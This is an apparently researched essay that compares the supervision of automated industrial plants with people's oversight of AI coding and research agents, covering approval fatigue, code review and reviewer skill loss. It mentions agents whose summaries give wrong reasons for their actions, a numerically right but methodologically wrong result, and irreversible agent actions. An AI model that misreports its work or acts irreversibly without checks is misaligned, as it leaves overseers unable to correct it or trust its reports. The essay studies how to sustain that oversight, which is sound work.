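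She also wanted automation to fail obviously. Engineers had thought people had an advantage over machines because human performance declines gradually instead of collapsing. Bainbridge thought computers should not copy this, because a gradual failure is hard to notice. She recommended that control systems detect unusual movements in the process as well as correct them. Such a system would warn the operator when scale in the reactor's cooling jacket made the valve creep open, though the operator would still have to find out why.

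Some failures leave time only for an automatic response. If that response can't be made reliable and the damage would be unacceptable, Bainbridge wrote, the plant should not be built. With slightly slower failures, operators may be able to gain time with responses they have practised until they can do them without thinking.

Bainbridge said that for operators to check a computer that makes better decisions than they do, it would have to use methods, and work at a speed, that they could follow, even if other methods were more efficient. Checking also takes effort. She cited a study in which people did worse with a computer's help because they still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer too.

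### Shared control of the process at Hunsfos

Between 1964 and 1967, the Hunsfos pulp and paper mill in southern Norway tried to give operators more control of the process. Engelstad, who supervised the experiment, describes it in *Socio-technical approach to problems of process control* (1969). It was one of four in a programme that Norway's employers' federation and trade unions jointly sponsored.

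The researchers worked in the department that cooked wood chips into pulp, screened the pulp and bleached it. They chose it after charting where each variation in the material arose, where people could detect it and where they could act on it. If operators there failed to correct certain variations in the timber, the mill could sell the paper only as a lower grade.

Each operator had a strictly defined job and little reason to share what he knew. One boilerman discovered that one of the four digesters was particularly good for a certain kind of wood, but kept this to himself. Information also went to the wrong people. About an hour after workers began screening a batch, the laboratory made a test sheet showing how clean the pulp was. The screener could have used it to adjust the equipment at once, but it went to the foreman, who was often away from his office.

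The programme set out to train operators for every task in the department and to give them their own repairman, more telephones and a place where anyone could see the latest measurements. Each shift would elect a representative. From January 1966, the mill also paid a small group bonus for pulp quality. The existing bonus rewarded the number of batches, even though the paper machines downstream limited production.

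| Measure | Before | During the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts between operators per shift | 26 (1965) | 44 (1967) |
| Operators' suggestions | About 1 a year (1958–64) | 53 at meetings in 1966 |
| Chlorine per ton of pulp (before = 100) | 100 | 84 |
| Pulp from each cubic metre of timber (before = 100) | 100 | 104 |

The average weekly quality bonus rose by 45% from the first half-year to the second, then settled 24% above its starting level. These gains overstate the effect of the new jobs. The mill received unusually variable timber in early 1966, apparently the baseline period, and deliveries returned to normal before the summer. Chemical use had also been falling before the experiment began.

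A change in how operators dealt with lignin, the substance that binds wood fibres together, is better evidence. Cooking dissolves most of the lignin, and bleaching removes much of the rest. The boilermen had been cooking the chips more than the standard called for, and the bleachers had been bleaching less. During the experiment both groups reversed this. Engelstad could explain the change only by supposing that operators had begun to look after the whole department instead of just their own stage. Operators did not change their strategy when managers became worried about the cost of materials that summer. They seem to have acted both on their own understanding of the process and on what the new bonus rewarded.

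The experiment had no comparison group. When Engelstad presented it at a conference, D. B. Brewster asked how he had avoided the Hawthorne effect, in which people work better because somebody is paying attention to them. Engelstad said he had done nothing to avoid it and would rather make it permanent. We therefore can't tell whether the training, the information, the bonus or the attention made the difference.

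Hunsfos protected the groups' ability to diagnose problems, especially to trace a problem in one part of the process to its source in another. Nobody tested how the groups handled an emergency or a false reading. They worked in the 1960s, when operators still controlled much of the process, so the results may not carry over to a plant where computers control most of it.

Shell built a chemical plant around similar ideas at Sarnia, Ontario, in the late 1970s. The company and the union planned the jobs together before the plant opened. Shift teams ran the entire process, and operators earned more as they learned more of its jobs. Zuboff thought operators needed this sort of incentive to learn. But qualifying in many jobs shows only that an operator can do each one when it is going roughly as expected.

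### Moving between the control room and the plant

Rotation is a cheaper way to broaden what operators know. In *Effective Control Center Design for a Better Operating Environment*, Cochran, Bullemer and Millner (1999) drew on observations of petrochemical plants that had merged several control rooms into one. They found few fully successful cases apart from newly built plants. Two of the three researchers worked for Honeywell, which sells control systems, and the other worked for Chevron.

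Board operators who never worked outside gradually lost touch with the equipment. One forgot that two drums were far apart because they were next to each other on the screen. Another forgot that how fast a tank filled depended on the flow of liquid, not on the speed of the display's computer. Board operators also could not see the informal lists that field operators kept of out-of-service equipment. Even putting everyone in one room did not guarantee that board operators would talk to each other, and in abnormal situations they mostly used the telephone.

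Cochran and colleagues say plants that rotated people between the control room and the field did better. They thought a company could also rotate the board job among part of a crew. Rotation would help operators connect a reading to a piece of equipment and judge whether the reading is plausible. The paper gives no count of plants or measure of operator performance, so it is useful mainly for showing what can go wrong. It is also consistent with what Böhle and Rose's operators, in a different country, believed about losing touch with the equipment.

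Rotation doesn't prepare people for rare events. Chemitech's operators rotated every three weeks, and most of those interviewed still felt unsure about emergencies. Rotation can also spread people across too many jobs, as US safety officials warned BP after the Toledo fire. That risk is probably lower when operators rotate between the screens and the equipment of one unit than when they rotate among several units.

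### Practice that regulators require

In nuclear power, US law specifies how much practice operators need. Under the federal regulations in eCFR's *Subpart F—Licenses*, the operator of a power reactor must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter to keep an active licence. This is 56 or 60 hours, roughly a ninth of a full-time job. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming, including a full tour of the plant and the handovers between shifts.

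The shift rule keeps operators familiar with their own plant and its current condition, and the tour reflects, in a small way, the view that judgment depends on contact with the equipment. But an operator can satisfy the rule with five uneventful shifts, spending 60 hours watching an automatic system without any practice at taking over from it.

Operators therefore also take a written examination and an annual operating test. In the standard training programme, they must practise responding to a loss of reactor coolant and a loss of electrical power every year, and to failed instruments and malfunctioning automatic controls every two years. They can do this on a simulator. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) may approve a different programme. Operators must also know about changes to the plant's design, such as the new instrument that nobody explained to operators at Toledo.

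These exercises cover all four parts of operator judgment, including doubting the instruments, which most other measures neglect. They are weakest on noticing, because operators on a simulator know that something is about to fail, while on a quiet night they have good reason to expect that nothing will. The exercises also include only faults that somebody has already thought of.

Two years may be too long between exercises, since the 2025 review of procedural skills found large losses of accuracy within months. Annette Kluge and Barbara Frank tested refresher training with people who learned to start up a simulated process and had to do it again after a gap. Practising in between helped, but the gap lasted only weeks. It is also easier to arrange training for remembering a start-up than for working out a fault that no procedure covers.

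Nobody can say how much the American rules achieve, because all the country's power reactors operate under them, so there are none without them to compare. The rules may also change. The NRC's *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026) lists a revision of the licensing rules, along with separate rules for advanced reactors and very small ones. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reports that in September the agency proposed more flexibility in licensing control-room staff.

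### Screens that show how the process fits together

Ecological interface design shows operators relationships they would otherwise have to work out from separate readings. Designers start with physical relationships that must always hold, such as the balance of flows into and out of a tank. They then draw the readings so that an operator can see when the readings don't fit the relationship.

At Texas City, a screen that drew the tower's inflow, outflow and level together would have made the contradiction between them hard to miss, even if its designer had not foreseen a wrongly set instrument. The operators would still have had to find out which of the three readings was wrong.

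Greg Jamieson tested screens of this kind with professional operators in a petrochemical simulator. Lau, Jamieson and colleagues (2008), in *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design*, report that his results supported many laboratory findings. They then ran a similar test for nuclear power. Six licensed crews used a simulator of their own type of plant, with three kinds of screen: a computerized version of the old wall panels, an improved version with small trend graphs, and ecological screens for the part of the plant around the turbine.

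Each crew went through six scenarios. Plant procedures covered the faults in three of them, and no procedure could resolve the other three. An expert gave 0 to 3 points for each thing the operator should have done, scoring the minutes before the first alarm separately from the 30 to 40 minutes after it.

The ecological screens clearly helped only when operators were monitoring the plant before the first alarm and no procedure covered the fault. Operators depend most on their own judgment in that situation. Once the alarms had started, the screens made little difference, although the researchers had expected them to. Lau and colleagues suggest this was because the later work involved less problem solving and the ecological screens kept the old controls for taking action.

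This evidence is encouraging but fairly thin. The experiment had only six turbine operators, and the effect accounted for about 12% of the variation in scores. The operators had also received about seven hours of training on the screens. The experiment could not show whether using the screens for years would deepen an operator's understanding or, as Bainbridge feared of very clear displays, make it unnecessary.

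### Fewer alarms, in order of importance

The usual targets for alarms come from EEMUA 191, a guide from a British-based association of industrial equipment users, and ISA-18.2, an American standard. Both treat an alarm as a signal that requires the operator to do something. Engineers are supposed to go through a plant's alarms one by one, record what the operator should do about each and how long the operator has to do it, and remove those that need no response. As a rule of thumb, an operator should get about one alarm every ten minutes in normal running. Only about one alarm in twenty should have the highest priority.

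The alarm rates at Toledo and Milford Haven were far higher. Neither plant was running normally, so the rates show that a plant can miss the target by a wide margin when meeting it matters, but not how far an average plant falls short on an average day.

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios*, tested whether ranking alarms helps. In the experiment, 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, ran a simulated formaldehyde plant through three faults. The group whose alarms were not ranked by importance took longer to respond, opened more screens than they needed, and sometimes followed the wrong procedure until it failed.

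Ranking did not solve every problem. In the hardest scenario, a supervisor told participants to attend only to the reactor alarm, but none could ignore the others. A fourth group also had advice from an AI system. Many in that group preferred the ordinary on-screen procedures and turned to the AI only when time was short. Those who tried to follow both sometimes thought the two conflicted and stopped using the AI. Trained operators might do better than students with an hour's practice, though Toledo's experienced operators were overwhelmed too.

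Alarm management helps operators keep noticing problems and frees some of their attention for diagnosis. An engineer has to decide beforehand which alarms will matter, so it helps least with unexpected combinations of faults. In the long run, a company that removes most of its alarms may also need another way to give operators the practice that Bainbridge thought alarms provided.

### Why the redesigns did not spread

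Progress at Hunsfos slowed in 1967, when managers turned to market problems and a programme of rebuilding. Operators had expected further changes that never came, and some told the researchers they were disappointed. Pulp quality stayed above its earlier level, but it stopped improving.

Engelstad thought a change in one department could not last unless the rest of the company changed too. Foremen were the clearest obstacle. They had been among the best operators, and they spent much of their time on awkward jobs that operators considered outside their duties. This left operators with less to learn and foremen with no time to plan. If operators ran the process, foremen would need retraining for a different job or would have no job. Senior operators also had privileges to protect under the old arrangement, and managers liked its narrow jobs because they were quick to teach. A national agreement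 with the union fixed the number of operator positions.

The idea spread within the company for a while. In 1968, a team of operators began running two paper machines without shift foremen, and after nine months Engelstad considered their productivity very satisfactory. The company's policy in 1964 had been to strengthen the foremen, but by 1969 it had a three-year plan to train operators in several skills and end the old kind of shift supervision.

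Companies also tend to count the savings from automation more carefully than the losses. Cochran and colleagues warned that a plant may credit a new central control room with savings that come from cutting staff or improving procedures. When the project breaks up a crew that has worked together for years, nobody enters the loss in a budget. A manager who wants to keep that crew has to justify its visible cost by pointing to upsets that did not happen.

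The nuclear industry had not widely adopted the new screens more than fifteen years after researchers proposed the method behind them. Lau and colleagues blamed this partly on a shortage of realistic tests. Such tests need a full simulator and licensed crews, which are scarce and expensive, and companies have little reason to pay for the tests until they are convinced the screens work.

Simulators have been easier to justify because they have uses besides training operators. *The control room levels up*, a 2017 brochure from the control-system vendor ABB, describes two simulators at Shell's Nyhamna gas plant in Norway. Operators train on them, and engineers use them to test every change to the automation before installing it. ABB also credits them with helping production start ahead of schedule. A company can therefore buy a simulator for its engineers, but it still has to decide each year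 how many hours operators will train on it.

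## How people supervise AI agents at work, and where the comparison with plants holds

Human oversight means supervising an AI system so that people notice and deal with its failures. Most evidence about how people oversee AI agents comes from programmers, who adopted them early. According to Anthropic, users of its programming agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

Suppose a developer asks an agent to let an online shop accept gift cards. The agent reads the shop's code, plans the change, edits the files, runs some tests and writes a summary. The developer checks the result and submits it as a pull request, which is a set of proposed changes that a colleague reviews before they go into the product. Two people may supervise the agent's work, but the reviewer usually sees only the finished change.

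### What developers check, and when

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used agents regularly. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The researchers found four kinds of oversight. Before the agent starts, developers restrict what it may do, for example by listing things it must never delete. They then draft a plan with the agent and divide the job into pieces small enough to check. They can watch the agent while it works, and they review what it has produced.

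This resembles the cycle that Sheridan and Hennessy described for supervisory control, except that the developers did very little monitoring. Most never looked at the agent's reasoning while it worked. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this was because the tasks were small and the agent finished before there was much to watch. Developers who caught a mistake partway through found it hard to redirect the agent. One preferred to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again, which a plant operator with a hot reactor cannot do.

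Most of the burden therefore fell on the final review. Developers found it hard to check code they had not written, and one spent quite a while working out how to change a font size. Each time the agent fixed something, they had to recheck the code in case it had changed something else. Many coped by assuming that the agent had followed the agreed plan, or by skimming its summary and the list of changes.

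They also treated passed tests as proof that the code was correct. In the gift-card example, a test might confirm that a $50 card has $20 left after a $30 purchase. The code could pass and still let two people spend the same $50 at the same moment. If the agent also wrote the tests, one misunderstanding could affect both. A controller with a drifting sensor has a similar problem.

The last shortcut was to trust the agent in unfamiliar areas, where developers were least able to check its work. One developer shipped a feature in a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He had read every line and said they "looked legit". Another gave two agents the same task and felt safer when they agreed, but agreement is evidence of a correct answer only if the agents tend to make different mistakes.

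One developer, however, read and approved every line because colleagues relied on him to know exactly what the code did. Developers also checked changes to old, interconnected systems more strictly than prototypes, which is sensible when attention is limited. The interviews can't show how many faults developers missed by taking shortcuts. They also date from July and August 2025, when these developers gave agents fairly small jobs. Skipping live monitoring is riskier when an agent works for hours.

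### A correct answer from one fly

Passi, who also worked on the interview study, did fieldwork with Ranjit Singh in a computational biology laboratory that was testing agents on ordinary research tasks. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a task that used video of fruit flies walking while a small light turned on and off. The agent had to calculate each fly's average speed with the light on and with it off, then average the results across the group.

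The lead researcher called the agent's result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The figures fell within the range the laboratory had set for a correct answer. But when the researchers examined the agent's method, they found that it had used one fly to represent all the others, and that fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed.

A made-up example shows why the method matters. Five flies have average speeds of 8, 10, 12, 14 and 16 millimetres a second. The group average is 12, and an agent that looks only at the third fly also reports 12. If the third fly in the next batch averages 18 and the other four have the same speeds as before, the group average is 13.2, but the agent reports 18.

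The laboratory had set up the task to test agents, so its researchers already knew roughly what the answer should be and were looking for mistakes. A scientist using the agent for new research would have neither advantage. Even comparing the output with a known answer, normally a strong check, would have missed this error.

Knowledge of flies helped with a different task, in which an agent had to label when a leg was on the ground. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so the lines showing their positions should rise and fall in opposite phase. If they don't, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. An operator makes the same sort of check when comparing a tank's inflow with its outflow.

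It has limits, though. One programming language that scientists use numbers the first frame of a video 0, and another numbers it 1. An agent that moves data between them without adjusting the frame numbers will attach every label to the wrong frame. The program will still run without an error, and the legs will still alternate on the graph.

Reading everything an agent did is rarely practical. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five cooperating agents worked out which two US presidents' birthplaces were farthest apart from west to east. They exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words to produce the names of two cities.

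### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Claude Code originally asked for permission before each action, such as running a command or changing a file, unless the user turned on automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between a user's message and the agent's stopping), compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times.

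Anthropic thinks experienced users had found a better way to supervise. They let the agent work and stepped in when something needed correcting, instead of approving every step. But they may instead have become complacent and stopped checking because the agent had a good record.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approved 97% of requests. That rate alone doesn't show whether users were paying attention, because a perfectly attentive user would approve 99% of requests if only one in a hundred were dangerous. In a test with dangerous commands, people caught 143 of 1,053, or 13.6%, according to the website Hyrax. They caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier caught 89% of the same commands.

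The decline resembles that in the vigilance experiments, although these people had to answer each request and so could not miss one by looking away. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the problem approval fatigue. Anthropic had a product to promote, but a catch rate of 13.6% is so low that users who stopped approving individual commands probably lost little protection. In August 2026, Anthropic made the classifier the default for most individual and team plans.

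People seem to judge an agent's plans more carefully than its permission requests. Hyrax reports that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code proposed and 3% of its permission requests. This supports the idea that supervision moved to a point where people had a meaningful decision to make. But reviewing a plan protects them only if the agent follows it.

The rise in interruptions is harder to interpret. Anthropic found that only 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical information or a correction. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users stopped it because they already had what they needed. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. Its data covered people who signed up since 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time of publication had averaged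 about five a day. Such heavy users may have supervised differently from the start.

Neither the approval rate nor the interruption rate shows how many of the agent's mistakes people missed. To choose between the two readings, researchers would need to know what share of serious errors novices and experienced users each caught on similar tasks.

### Twice the code, with less review

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed each month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3. The researchers estimated that developers' own use of AI had multiplied output by about 1.5, but could not tell how much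 of the remaining increase also came from AI. The typical pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces.

The share of pull requests that reverted, or undid, an earlier change did not rise, but total output had grown, so there were still more faulty changes to deal with. The researchers estimated that reverts per developer had grown 1.4 times while all pull requests had grown 1.8 times.

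People reviewed much less of this code:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests with only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. After the target was announced, reviewers wrote about 9% more comments on AI-written code than on other changes of similar size by the same author, so they were not singling it out for less attention.

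The steady revert share could mean that the agents and automated reviewers were doing good work, or that human comments had rarely prevented this kind of fault anyway. It could also mean that faults were going unnoticed, since somebody has to discover a problem before undoing the change that caused it. A low revert rate, like a plant's safe record, is therefore reassuring only if someone would have noticed the trouble. He and colleagues treat their result as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that many defects never lead to a revert and that reverts are a poor guide to how hard the code will be to maintain.

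*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found a similar trend in leading open-source AI projects, where output grew and reviewers wrote fewer comments per line of code. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), Newman, Bird and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at a multinational software company and surveyed 2,590 in July and August 2026. About 71% of those asked said their reviews had shifted towards larger questions, such as whether the design was right, and 14% disagreed. Zuboff saw the same shift towards more abstract judgment in the pulp mills.

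But 47% also said they more often reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to, while 19% said this happened less often. Among respondents, 49% thought authors had become worse at explaining their own changes, and 26% thought they had become better. But pull request descriptions had improved. An agent can write a clear description of a change that the author doesn't understand, so reviewers can no longer take a good description as a sign that the author has thought the change through.

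Developers who used AI to review code reported no less difficulty keeping up than those who didn't, although 78% of those asked thought it had improved the quality of their reviews. They may have started using AI because they were already overloaded. Only about 9% of the developers contacted responded, and all worked for one company, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere.

### Whether supervisors are losing the skills they need

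For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. Survey respondents used Claude in about 59% of their work on average, but more than half said they could fully hand over to it no more than a fifth of their work.

The company described a "paradox of supervision," in which checking Claude's code requires programming skills that people may lose by using Claude. One engineer explained that anyone who tracks down a difficult fault by hand also reads a lot of irrelevant code, and learns how the system works by doing so. Claude goes straight to the problem, so the engineer doesn't learn this.

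An experienced engineer said he mainly used AI when he already knew what the answer should look like, which he had learned to judge by programming "the hard way". Bainbridge worried about the same reliance on hands-on experience in plants whose operators had once run them manually. Some engineers occasionally did tasks that Claude could have done, to keep their own skills sharp.

Others disagreed. One thought lost skills would come back if needed. Another said "getting rusty" mattered only if programming returned to how it was before AI, which he didn't expect. That is a good answer for someone worried about having to write code alone again, but it doesn't help someone who must judge whether an agent's code is safe. There may also not be enough time to regain lost skills during a serious failure.

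These were opinions, and Anthropic did not test whether anyone had become worse at finding errors. Respondents knew their answers were not anonymous, and people with strong views may have been more likely to take part. The randomized trial with an unfamiliar programming library is better evidence that some ways of using AI can stop people from learning to debug, but it covered only one session.

The loss could also spread through teams. Some senior staff at Anthropic said that junior colleagues now asked them fewer questions. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 62% agreed that reviewing code felt less like mentoring than before, while 19% disagreed. At Chemitech, operators learned much of their job from others on the shift. One senior engineer admitted that a junior developer who asks Claude may get a better answer faster, but senior colleagues then no longer find out what the junior doesn't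 understand.

By 2026, some people at AI companies had largely stopped reading code. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." They also quote an Anthropic employee who described days when everything broke and he realized he had no idea what he had been doing.

### How far the comparison holds

People who supervise AI agents have some of the same problems as plant operators, but their jobs differ in important ways.

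| | Plant operator | Person supervising an agent | Who has it easier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Keep known readings within limits | Often open-ended and partly unwritten | Operator |
| Information | Mostly from sensors | Partly from the agent's own account | Operator |
| System | May stay much the same for years | A new model may arrive within months | Operator |
| Colleagues | A trained crew | Often none until someone reviews the work | Operator |
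| Practice | Automation does the routine control | The agent does the routine work | Neither |
| Responsibility | Answers for equipment seen through screens | Answers for work seen through summaries | Neither |
| Records | Readings, logs and people's memories | Potentially every command and change | Supervisor, if the records are readable |
| Repeating a failure | Needs a simulator | Often cheap | Supervisor |
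| Time to respond | Set by the process | Often as long as needed | Supervisor |

The differences in the first four rows are the main objections to comparing agents with plants. They are real, but most make an agent harder to supervise, so they are poor reasons to ignore what happened in control rooms.

Operators can measure how far a reactor is from its target temperature, but an agent asked to make a shop's payment page easier to use has no such number. The user has to decide what a good result would be, sometimes after seeing a bad one. Part of the standard may also be unwritten. Newman and colleagues heard that agents working on old software often couldn't tell which of its conventions developers still wanted to follow. Chemitech's written instructions had similar gaps, which its operators knew how to fill.

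A plant operator's sensors can be wrong, but the controller doesn't write their readings. An AI agent chooses what to put in its summary, which may confidently give the wrong reason for something the agent did. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that this happened about 10% of the time. Supervisors can check some things independently, for example by using ordinary software to list exactly which lines of a file changed. Like a valve position reading, the list reliably shows what happened but not whether it was a good idea.

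Operators could also spend years learning one plant's peculiarities, such as the coating inside autoclave 24. By contrast, Anthropic released three major models between September 2025 and February 2026, during He and colleagues' study. A user who has learned where one model tends to fail may be wrong about the next, and may keep trusting it with a task it does badly or checking a task it does well. Knowledge of the work itself lasts longer, since a biologist who knows how flies walk can use that knowledge to check any model's work.

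Operators usually had colleagues who could notice what they had missed, as the people beside the shaking pipe did at Toledo. A developer may run several agents alone. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* usually has three or four working in parallel and checks on them when he needs to, though he takes more care when the work affects other teams. Code review adds a second person, but in He and colleagues' study of one company, reviewers were increasingly likely to approve changes without comment or not look at them.

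The strongest argument for the comparison is that both jobs can get harder as the machine gets better. In 2025, developers corrected their agents constantly, which kept them in practice. Passi and Singh argue that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one because people become complacent. If Bainbridge was right that skills fade most in the plants that run best, developers in 2025 had not yet seen the worst of the problem.

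The comparison with plants also holds for responsibility. Passi and Singh use the phrase "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a failure that others shaped, as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash. Esso tried to put James Ward in this position after Longford. A developer who approves an agent's code may be in the same position if the employer set an output target that left no time to read it. One developer Newman and colleagues interviewed complained that responsibility had moved from whoever writes code to whoever reviews it.

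Supervisors of agents also have advantages over plant operators. If the gift-card code fails, a developer can look up every command the agent ran, restore the earlier version and try again in a copy of the shop that no customer uses. Investigators at Toledo could not run the accident again. But the agent may take a different route on a second run and not repeat its mistake, and the problem may not appear without customers using the shop.

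The most useful difference between supervising a plant and supervising an AI agent is time. An operator who takes over an overheating reactor has to understand it while it gets hotter, but a developer can usually put off deciding on a doubtful change until the next day. Bainbridge's warnings about clumsy take-overs therefore matter less for most programming. Her warning about checking a machine that makes better decisions than its supervisor matters more, because extra time doesn't help someone who can't tell whether the code is right.

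This advantage disappears when an agent acts directly on the world, for example by emailing a customer or deleting a company's live database. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public service were irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 500 actions a day would take four irreversible ones on average, and a user who reviews the work in the evening would be too late to prevent them.

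## What AI oversight should take from the control room

Researchers draw different lessons from automated plants about how to supervise AI. Some would keep overseers skilled through regular practice. Others would make safety depend less on any individual overseer. A third approach is to leave routine checking to machines and have people set goals and handle exceptions. An organization can combine these approaches, but with limited money and reviewer time, it has to decide which to rely on most.

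The choice depends partly on what the overseer is for. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three aims. In handover, a person takes over when the AI fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In error detection, a person spots a bad output and decides whether to override it. Synergy is the most demanding, because the person and the AI together have to do better than either would alone. Bainbridge wrote mainly about handover, whereas someone who reviews an agent's code is mostly trying to detect errors.

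### Keeping the overseer skilled

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising an agent wears down the abilities it requires. Like Bainbridge, they think people get less practice as the machine gets better. They also describe a problem that plants did not have. Developers may train agents on user approval, so if tired users approve whatever reads well, training could reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make the next mistake harder to spot. They present this feedback loop as a possibility and do not show that it has happened.

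Their first remedy is deliberate friction, which makes the user stop and think at chosen moments. For example, reviewers might record their own verdict before seeing the agent's recommendation, to avoid being swayed by it. An agent could also pause before a consequential step and offer several options instead of one to approve. The second remedy is rotation, in which people switch between tasks, or between working with and without AI on the same task. The third is skill practice, in which overseers regularly do the underlying work unaided. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output and offering people who miss them a break, a different task or retraining.

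Friction has some support from the experiment in which maritime students had to enter readings before a computer advised them. But it loses its effect if it is constant, as happened with Claude Code's permission requests. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that users may also dislike systems that stop them from relying too heavily on AI. They warn that tracking how long people spend on each review is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people tend to game a measure once it becomes a target. For example, a reviewer judged on minutes per change can leave the page open without reading it.

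One objection is that the danger is overstated and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence that partly supports this. Reviews of classroom studies found that calculators improved students' skills, and the colonoscopy study often cited as a sign of deskilling included only nineteen doctors. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, but an agent requires the user to authorize its actions while keeping track of a long plan. They also think agents are changing too quickly for people to adapt.

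The reply shows that an agent is harder to supervise than a search engine, but not that supervisors lose their skills. Mitchell and colleagues base the claim about lost skills partly on a brain-activity study of people writing essays with AI. Margondai and colleagues treat this study as suggestive at most, because it had only 54 participants and other researchers have criticized its analysis. The older research on skills that people stop using supports the claim better and makes regular practice a sensible precaution, though nobody has yet shown that practice keeps the overseers of AI agents effective.

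Mitchell and colleagues agree that better explanations and logs are necessary, but they dispute another objection, that these tools would solve the problem without any practice. They point out that a clearer log doesn't help someone who is too tired to read it or can't recognize a mistake in it.

### Why a better checker can leave weaker reviewers

An organization may let its reviewers' skills decline even if it foresees the loss. Gan and Gan model an organization whose staff review work with the help of an automated checker. In software, for instance, the checker might scan each change for known kinds of fault. The model combines three sources of evidence about whether an error is present:

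total evidence (E) = basic evidence + reviewers' skill + checker

Basic evidence is what someone without special training could use, such as whether the program runs. The chance of catching an error is then:

chance of detection = Φ(√E − 1.645)

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the number in brackets. The 1.645 comes from assuming that reviewers wrongly reject 5% of sound work. Without a limit like this, they could catch every error by rejecting everything.

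Each extra unit of evidence helps less than the one before. In Gan and Gan's illustration, basic evidence is 0.25, a weak checker adds 2.25 and a strong one adds 16. Training reviewers from a skill of 0.48 to 1.48 would raise detection from 53% to 64% with the weak checker, but only from 99.3% to 99.5% with the strong one, which is hardly worth paying for. If the strong checker failed, the same training would raise detection from 21.5% to 37%. But a working checker has only a 3% chance of failing in the next period, so the organization gives this benefit little weight.

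Gan and Gan calculate how much skill an organization would keep if it minimized the combined cost of training, practice and errors:

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Detection while it works | Detection when it first fails | Detection ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

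These results come from a model whose numbers Gan and Gan chose for illustration, not from workplace measurements. They show that a better checker could lead to much worse performance when it fails, but not how often this happens or how large the drop would be in a real company.

The organization in the model has reason to be careful, because it bears the full loss from every error it misses. Over a long period, it misses 8.8% of errors with the best checker and 15.0% with the weakest, so the better checker is worth having. But during interruptions, it misses 41.3% with the best and 23.0% with the weakest. A company that can tolerate an occasional bad week might reasonably accept this tradeoff.

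An organization that can't tolerate periods of poor error detection needs a minimum standard as well as a good average. In the illustration, an organization with the best checker would pay about 15% more to guarantee that it could always detect at least half of errors. With the other two checkers, the guarantee would cost nothing extra because the organization already keeps enough skill. The incentive to keep skill is weaker when customers or the public bear most of the harm. If an organization with the intermediate checker bears only 30% of the harm, the share of errors it detects at the start of an interruption falls from 50% to 23%.

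Promising to retrain people after the checker fails does not solve the problem, because training takes time. Suppose reviewers need a skill level of 1 and lose 10% of their skill each period, and that training begun when the checker fails first helps four periods later. Reviewers who start at exactly 1 will have 0.9 at the next decision, then 0.81 and 0.729. To have 1 left at the last decision before the training takes effect, they need:

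starting skill = 1 ÷ 0.9³ ≈ 1.372

The organization therefore has to hold about 37% more skill than the minimum before anything goes wrong. The size of this reserve depends heavily on how fast skills fade. If they faded by 15% per period, the rate used in the table, the organization would need about 63% more than the minimum. It would need less if some trainees were already partway through a course, or if people got practice by checking work by hand during the interruption.

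The model's main result depends on the assumption that a good checker makes skill less useful. Some tools make skill more useful, for example by producing detailed findings that only an expert can interpret. A company with such a tool might keep more skill as the tool improved. The model also leaves out people's tendency to defer to a checker that is wrong.

A company could measure how well its reviewers catch errors by testing them, with and without the checker, on a mixture of sound work and work with planted errors. Gan and Gan calculate that 100 cases of each kind would be enough to distinguish a reviewer who catches half of errors from one who catches 90%. That would not be enough to detect a single period's decline. Like simulator exercises, such a test covers only the kinds of fault that somebody has thought of.

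### Making safety depend less on the overseer

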